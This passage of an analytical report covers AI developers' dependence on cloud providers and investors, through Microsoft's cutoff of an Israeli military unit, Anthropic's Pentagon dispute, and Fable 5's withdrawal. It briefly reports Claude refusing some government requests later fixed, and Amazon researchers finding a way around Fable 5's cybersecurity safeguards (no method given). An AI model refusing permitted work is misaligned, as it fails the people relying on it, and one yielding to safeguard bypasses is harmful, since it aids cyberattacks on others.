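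The main objection to Heim's proposal is that it would give more power to companies that already have a great deal. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, argue that the leading proprietary models reach customers mainly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and largely bypass European providers. Even DeepL, a German translation company that had advertised that it used its own servers, told customers in April 2026 that it would start using Amazon's cloud. If those three companies enforced the rules, a developer they all refused would have few alternatives. The three would also be inspecting their own competitors, and smaller cloud providers might struggle to pay for the checks.

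However, providers can already cut customers off under their own terms, as Amazon did with Parler. A law could limit that power by requiring notice, allowing appeals and leaving the decision to a regulator. Without such limits, the objection seems stronger than the case for the checkpoint, at least while the providers also sell competing models.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military customer in 2025 shows how a provider enforces its own rules. In August, The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

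Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it opened a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

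Microsoft's reviewers worked from the company's own records, including accounts, internal documents and emails, and didn't read the customer's files. They found support for parts of the Guardian's story, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

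These are the kinds of records that Heim and his co-authors wanted providers to use. They helped Microsoft confirm an accusation by journalists, but hadn't led it to act earlier. Large-scale training may be easier to spot because the number of chips is a warning sign, whereas a store of phone calls can look like any other large archive.

Microsoft needed no court order to withdraw the services, and did so despite the customer's importance. But it withdrew only some services from one unit, and its own staff were protesting against its work with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. A legal duty on all providers would make such moves harder, but it would also leave a customer wrongly accused by one provider with no other provider to use.

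## Anthropic's two disputes of 2026: the Pentagon's demands and the suspension of Fable 5

Microsoft cut off a military customer for breaking its rules, but in 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to punish Anthropic for having rules the department disliked. A few months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models after Amazon's chief executive told officials about a weakness in one of them. The pressure came from the government both times, but some of it reached Anthropic through the companies that fund, host and sell Claude.

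### Two bans in a military contract

The fullest account of the first dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

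Anthropic allowed the military more than it allows ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. It couldn't enforce either ban by technical means. Once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask the model, change the model or switch it off. The bans were only promises in a contract, so Anthropic had formal control over these uses but little effective control.

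The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a wider rollout of Claude, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

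Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the bans by email from December to March. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The emails became public at the end of June, and The Next Web concluded that the dispute was really about who decides how the military uses AI.

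Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for exceptions to the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it would have loosened the bans. But a commander who had to call a private company during an operation could reasonably see it as a veto.

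### The ultimatum and Anthropic's suppliers

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military computer systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude endangered the military and that the military needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

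The next day, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made each choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of the machines that trained and ran Claude, along with its largest sales channels. Google would have been less vulnerable to a similar threat against its Gemini models, because it runs them in its own data centres.

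Anthropic told the court that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company in a lawsuit has reason to overestimate its losses, but the government offered no evidence against the figure. The estimate seems to cover only lost customers, and losing access to the cloud providers' machines would have been far worse.

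By the test for threats, Anthropic should have given in unless it valued its own bans extremely highly or doubted that Hegseth could carry out the worst part of the threat. The second seems more likely. The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that the government later conceded that the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had no basis in law. But an illegal order can still do damage until a judge blocks it. Judge Lin blocked this one on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and Lin (2026) delayed the ruling's effect for another week.

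Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours of Trump's announcement. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The big cloud providers went on selling Claude, so they don't seem to have followed Hegseth's words literally. His formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower than those words. It excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems but didn't forbid contractors from having other dealings with the company.

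### What investors did

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic's largest backers stayed quiet in public. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Hegseth around this time and declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up, according to two unnamed people who had heard about the meeting. Amazon declined to comment.

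One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and still hoped for a settlement. Another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. If so, the silence was partly Anthropic's choice and is poor evidence that investors opposed the bans. Amazon also had reason to stay out of the dispute, because taking either side could have cost it money. It had military contracts to protect, and Anthropic was the largest user of its Trainium chips.

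TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, and three similar associations also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Their members include Amazon and Google, which could back Anthropic's case this way without signing anything themselves. Other trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" and feared similar treatment without a proper hearing. Companies can share these concerns whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

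The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes the docket of a second case, in Washington. The docket lists a brief from investors and business associations, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, and another from Google and OpenAI employees acting in a personal capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft didn't file briefs under their own names in that case.

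Anthropic kept both bans, so any investor who privately urged Amodei to give way failed to persuade him. Amazon had no formal way to insist because its shares carry no votes. The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from raising money either. By mid-June it had closed a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation, according to Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

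On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. Albergotti reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI's contract also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By Altman's account, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

But Altman also said that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". If the contract bans only what existing law and policy forbid, it is compatible with "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed more. Hegseth's January instruction makes this narrower reading of OpenAI's contract more likely. Amodei, who was not neutral because he had just lost a customer to a competitor, reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information published.

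OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier, which made its threat easier to carry out. The agreement also limited what Anthropic's refusal could achieve, since a developer's rules can't prevent a use that a rival will allow. The Pentagon still seems to have wanted Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

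### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as it explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). That court heard the challenge under the second law.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Judge blocks the government's measures, 26 March | Judges refuse to suspend the designation, 8 April |
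| Main ruling | Measures unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Later steps | Pentagon remains free to choose other suppliers | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, 13 October |

In California the government first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models running on Pentagon systems, the government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. Lin found this implausible, partly because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for publicly criticising them, and that this violated its right to free speech.

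Some facts supported the Pentagon's position. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Lin noted that the record didn't show what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

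The Washington judges took a broader view of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also counted past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

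The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two decisions are partly compatible. The California case depended on whether the government had wanted to punish Anthropic and on a law about sabotage. In Washington, the majority held that the second law didn't require a bad motive on the company's part. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it relies on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin also allowed, but a weaker reason to stop that supplier's other customers from dealing with it.

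The designation that survived affects Anthropic's cloud partners much less than Hegseth's announcement would have. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but Amazon can still rent machines to Anthropic and sell Claude to everyone else. Even so, Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The ruling could also make restrictions on use more expensive for other developers, because a cloud provider that sells to the military now has a reason to prefer models without them.

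The dispute was still unsettled in late November. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

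### Whether Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic kept both disputed bans but offered to drop most of its other limits on military use, so a large customer got it to offer concessions before it refused to go further.

It is less clear which limits apply now. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms still ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Both limits go well beyond the two bans that Anthropic kept in the negotiations. Anthropic may have offered to drop the wider limits in a new contract that the two sides never signed, in which case the old terms would still apply. Michael may also have been describing the bans loosely, since he was defending the designation on television.

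### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The second dispute moved much faster, and many of its details come from unnamed people close to one company or the other.

- **9 June.** Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It is a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against cyberattacks.
- **That week.** Amazon's researchers tested Fable and found a way around its safeguards, which could let users obtain information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.
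- **11 June.** Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Nolan attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon.
- **12 June.** Officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning and set a deadline of 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide.

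The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export wherever it happens. Anthropic considered the order an effective ban. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) that the order applied even to Canadian and British researchers on Anthropic's staff.

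Anthropic said publicly that the government believed there was a way around a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding weaknesses in software. Amazon didn't immediately comment. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cited one unnamed person who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns that week. If other executives also raised concerns, Amazon's call may have mattered less than Nolan's account suggests.

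The two main accounts also favor the companies they come from. People close to Amazon describe a chance remark on a call about another subject, which makes Jassy look less like he was trying to get a competitor's product banned. People close to Anthropic describe an ultimatum without warning, which makes the government look unreasonable. Both accounts can be true, and Reuters independently supports the main point that Jassy spoke to officials before the order.

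Anthropic was offering Fable models to business customers again by September. How much Amazon's warning mattered depends partly on what Anthropic had to change before then. If officials insisted on stronger filters, the warning had a lasting effect on what Fable refuses to do, but if they let Fable return unchanged, the main effect was a period of lost sales.

### Amazon as a safety check

Amazon's behaviour can be seen as a good example of an outside check on a developer. Its researchers found a real weakness and told Anthropic first. Jassy then reported it to officials who were already worried about the danger Mythos posed to the financial system. According to Nolan's sources, he also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, so he wasn't asking for action against Anthropic alone.

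Amazon also stood to lose from the warning. If its stake was the same then as in November, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it about $1.4 billion, on top of any lost Bedrock fees. As a host, it had a legitimate interest in caution, because criminals who used Fable through Bedrock would have run their attacks partly on Amazon's machines.

### Amazon as a rival

Bedrock also offers Amazon's own models and those of OpenAI, which Amazon is funding too. A customer who lost access to Fable could switch to one of these without leaving Amazon, so Amazon could recover some of the lost sales while Anthropic lost them all.

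Amazon may also have been unhappy about Fable's data rules, which undermined Amazon's promises to Bedrock customers. No public evidence connects the rules with Jassy's call, but they gave Amazon a reason to complain about Anthropic the same week he made it.

Jassy went to the government within two days of the launch. Security researchers often give a company weeks or months to fix a flaw before publishing it. Telling officials in private is different from publishing, and a dangerous model on general sale may justify acting faster. Still, an executive whose company had a stake in Anthropic and competing products might have given Anthropic longer to respond.

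The evidence fits the first reading better, mainly because Amazon told Anthropic first and had so much money at stake. But a conflict of interest can affect which flaws a company looks for, even if every flaw it reports is real. Amazon's treatment of other models would be stronger evidence. If its researchers test Amazon's and OpenAI's models as hard as they tested Fable, and Jassy reports comparable weaknesses in them, there would be little reason left for suspicion. Jassy was reportedly worried about all the leading developers, but officials acted against only one.

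### Whether an unconnected company could have had the same effect

Fable was on general sale, so any security company could have tested it, and Amazon didn't need to be an investor or a host to find the weakness. Jassy reached officials because he runs one of the largest companies in the country and was already talking to the White House. The head of a large bank could probably have got the same hearing from Bessent, whose main concern was the financial system. A small security company with the same evidence might have waited weeks for a reply.

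Amazon's stake may still have made the warning more persuasive. Officials could easily dismiss a complaint from a pure competitor, but an investor that reports a danger in a company it partly owns seems to be acting against its own interest. Anthropic's relations with the administration also mattered. Nolan reports that the Pentagon dispute had deepened hostility towards Anthropic among Trump's technology officials, although The Straits Times noted that tensions had been easing in parts of the government. A similar warning about a developer with better relations might have led to a private request for a fix.

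An unconnected company couldn't have played the partners' role in the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's order was so threatening because Anthropic's suppliers also supplied the military. Anthropic could hardly have avoided this by choosing different cloud providers, since the three largest all sell to the Pentagon. Owning its machines would have helped, although its chipmakers and builders might also have had military customers.

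| | Pentagon dispute | Fable 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | Fewer limits on military use | No access for foreign nationals |
| Time to respond | Three days | 90 minutes, according to an unnamed source |
| What Anthropic did | Refused, then sued | Disabled both models worldwide |
| Role of partners | Hegseth's order would have cut them off from Anthropic | Amazon reported the weakness |
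| Could an unconnected company have done the same? | No | Probably, with similar access to officials |

Anthropic could hold out in the first dispute because the Pentagon wanted it to sign a new contract, and it could refuse while the courts considered the threats. In the second dispute, in June, the government used an export control to order it to block users, and defying such an order can be a crime.

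Amazon could also have acted alone in June by removing Fable from Bedrock. The model would still have been available directly from Anthropic and through Google and Microsoft, much as Unit 8200 could turn to Amazon after Microsoft cut it off. A government order reached every platform at once. A partner that wants a model withdrawn may therefore achieve more by persuading officials than by using its contractual rights. The contracts and share terms that limit a partner's power over a developer do not prevent it from lobbying officials in this way.

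## Models that dependent developers held back or limited

In April 2026, two months before the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic chose not to put a new model on general sale. OpenAI has also delayed or restricted models. So a developer that depends on outside investors and cloud providers can sometimes withhold a model. It is harder to tell whether it would do so if the delay were expensive and a large partner objected.

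### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

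Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, about 0.6% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. Five of the eleven partners (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) supply Anthropic with machines or chips. Including them made sense because much of the world's software runs on their products, but it exempted the companies best placed to object to the restriction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also sell the model to other participants through their own platforms.

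On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic reworked Fable's safeguards during the government-ordered suspension and restored the models in early July.

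Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or it may have lowered its standard. Judging by the dates in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it had filed confidentially for its stock market listing on about 1 June, so it had more reason than usual to want new revenue. There is no public evidence that an investor asked for the launch. Competition doesn't explain the date well. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, although one strong competitor could have been closer.

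Amodei counts the restriction among the choices that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. In an October reply to a critic, which Zvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting until June. He said that many companies used the time to secure their systems.

### Whether Anthropic was short of machines

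OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it lacked computing power, according to Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors, so its claim alone is weak evidence. A draft announcement that Anthropic accidentally leaked is better evidence. Victoria, in *Anthropic's server proble*, quotes the draft as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and says the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic was also limiting its customers' use at busy times that week. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, notes that Anthropic has said safety was its only motive.

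A computing shortage fits the timing, since Fable 5 went on sale five weeks after Anthropic announced its first deal for SpaceX's machines, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that protect important software over those that would pay most. Nor does it explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted after June, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of one model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Anthropic still limits the Mythos models to vetted organisations, long after it began using the new machines.

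Anthropic could have had both motives in April. If so, it gave up less through the restriction than Amodei suggests, because it couldn't have served many more customers anyway.

Caution may also have brought in business. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, though its author found Fable very impressive. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in May, while its best model was unavailable to ordinary customers. That is strong evidence against the idea that a dependent developer must sell access to every model it has to keep its funding, at least when it is growing as fast as Anthropic was.

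### Staged releases at OpenAI

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 for a second time, saying the company needed to run more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later. The delay probably cost the company little, because it was giving the model away and lost no direct sales.

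In a second case, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it launched in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity ability under its own rules. Paying ChatGPT users got it immediately, but OpenAI held back general access through its API and sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model. Security professionals could apply for fuller access.

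Azure was the only outside cloud allowed to sell OpenAI's API at the time, so the restriction also delayed some of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft isn't known to have complained. OpenAI still had subscription income during the delay, which made it much easier to bear than a complete halt.

### Written promises to pause

Promising in advance to stop should make it harder for a developer to continue when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic published such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and both have since loosened them.

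| Policy | When work had to stop | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Training, if safety measures fell behind the models' abilities | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless state close to losing control of its AI |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Training or release, until the required safeguards were ready | Could lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
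| Anthropic, February 2026 | No automatic pause; executives judge the risks in a written report | Board and trust must approve a report that relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release above "medium" risk, development above "high" | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release of "high" models without sufficient safeguards, and development of "critical" ones | Could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones |

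In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before deployment. It also promised that its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause, which would have given them less reason to object.

Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. According to Askayo (2026) in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, Anthropic argues that some safeguards may be impossible without collective action across the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Nathan Calvin of the policy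 group Encode, whose criticism Amodei answered in October, listed the change among Anthropic's failures, and Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility.

Before using its 2025 exception, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These exceptions all concern competitors, and none mentions investors, lenders or cloud providers. This fits the view that competition is the main pressure, but it isn't strong evidence, because a company would be unlikely to publish a rule letting it lower its standards when a lender asked. A dependent developer can also give a competitor's behaviour as the official reason for a launch it needs for financial reasons.

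Sharma proposes a way to check whether a developer can afford to keep a promise to pause. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on cash and staff pay. Anthropic would pass this test in 2026 but might not by 2029.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its mission against profit but doesn't have to put the mission first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that mission as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The board could therefore delay a model for safety reasons, or launch it for financial ones, and defend either decision as a fair balance.

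In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its mission may cost them money. It writes that it may delay releases, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. It also warns that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports. The company gives no assurance that it will achieve its purpose, a caveat the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) treats with some scorn. These warnings don't commit Anthropic to delaying a release, but they would help it defend a delay if shareholders sued.

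The trust meant to protect the mission also has less power than its board majority suggests. A committee that the founders will probably control must approve one of the trust's four directors, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't control the company's everyday decisions and would have to remove directors if it disagreed with them.

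Anthropic depends heavily on frequent launches. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure overstates the revenue a delay would cost, since some of those customers would have kept using an older Claude model. Still, it suggests that customers move quickly to the newest model and might move just as quickly to a competitor's. Anthropic also acknowledged in its IPO filing that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits.

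For this reason Anthropic has wanted the whole industry to slow down together. In June it said that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). In September Amodei repeated the call for an industry slowdown, and ten days later Anthropic released what it called its best model. Zvi, who read the prospectus closely for the newsletter thezvi, concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own.

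That conclusion was a little too strong. In the same prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. On 30 November Amodei announced the delay more prominently, saying it was at least six weeks and was meant to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). He said that no security incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. For 14 days, Anthropic also bars its staff from using any new model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors, except for safety work.

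The delay to pretraining won't affect sales for months because, as Tech Trenches points out, the models that bring in revenue this quarter had already arrived. A more direct test is Anthropic's decision to hold back general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes this as a pause on all new frontier models, while Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer ones.

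Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the delay, or at least not minded it, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

### Google, which needs no outside cloud

Google depends less on outside money and computing than Anthropic and OpenAI do, so if dependence were the main reason for hurried releases, Google should be noticeably more patient. It was in 2021 and 2022, when it kept its capable conversational model, LaMDA, from general use, partly because executives worried that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to users in March 2023. Google's funding and computing resources had changed little in those months, so competition is a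 much more likely reason for the shift.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to free users a few days later, but did not publish the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, until about three weeks after the launch. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model was ready for general availability. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

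OpenAI, which did depend on outside investors and cloud providers, had done much the same that February, when it launched its deep research tool on the 2nd but didn't publish the safety document until the 25th. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. But if a self-funded company and a dependent one both publish late by about the same amount of time, dependence probably isn't the main reason for the delay.

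Google has kept up this pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Google answers to Alphabet's shareholders, but its releases show that a developer can release models quickly even when it doesn't depend on outside lenders or cloud providers.

### Telling competition from dependence

Researchers could compare how much different developers shorten their tests when a competitor launches a strong model. In an invented example, Google and a dependent developer both normally test for ten weeks, but after the launch Google tests for seven weeks and the dependent developer for five. Google's three-week cut is an estimate of the effect of competition. Dependence could explain at most the other developer's additional two-week cut, and probably less, because a company that sells only AI has more to lose from competition than Google does,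 whoever funds it.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 greatly increased its cash, so its testing before and after can be roughly compared, as OpenAI's can before and after its contract with Microsoft was loosened. If Anthropic now tests its models for longer while competition stays as strong, its earlier need for money may have shortened its testing.

Such comparisons are often hard to interpret because competition and finance change together. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was and after Google had invested in Anthropic. Either event could explain the change. Launch dates are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, in the same weeks that Google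 was launching its Gemini 4 models, so the timing could reflect financial motives, competition or both.

Dependence and competition can also strengthen each other. A competitor's launch makes delay more expensive for everyone, and a developer with little cash can't sustain a delay as long. Internal records would help most in separating the two causes, especially those showing the planned launch date, the date the tests ended, and managers' reason for changing the launch date. A message about a missed funding condition would suggest dependence, and one about a competitor's announcement would suggest competition.

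Outsiders also undercount the models that developers withhold, because developers rarely announce models they decide not to sell. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card without selling it commercially. Anthropic described its decision about the first Claude only when it was ready to release it, and OpenAI hasn't named the models that its safety committee delayed. Even an announced delay can be hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for pretraining.

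This makes dependent developers look less able to withhold models than they are. But companies also have reason to publicise restraint that flatters them and keep quiet about launches they should have delayed, so the known cases aren't a representative sample. An evaluator with inside access could correct some of this bias. From August to October 2026, the nonprofit METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to measure how fast the company's models were improving. In a similar review, it could record each model's planned and actual launch dates, and which models the company never launched.

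## Earlier cases of organisations that depended on a larger partner

Large cloud providers have funded AI developers for less than a decade, too short a time to show how such partnerships usually turn out. Small biotechnology firms, however, have relied on large drug companies since the 1970s. The small firms had promising research but lacked the drug companies' cash, factories and sales staff. In 1998 biotechnology firms raised $6.2 billion from alliances with drug companies, three times as much as from private and public share sales combined.

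### How a small firm's finances affect its contracts

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied 200 alliances that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. They counted how many of 25 rights each contract gave to the company paying for the research. The rights included managing clinical trials, making and selling the drug, owning the patents, delaying scientific papers and sitting on the small firm's board. They tested a 1994 theory by Aghion and Tirole, in which control goes to whichever side would make the product most valuable, provided the research firm has enough money.

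Richer research firms tended to keep more rights. *Supplemental Materials for The Control of Technology Alliances* reports a correlation of −0.21 between a firm's cash and the number of rights it gave up, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation for total assets was the same. Among the financing companies, the number of rights given up was clearly correlated with cash (+0.20) but not with revenue or total assets.

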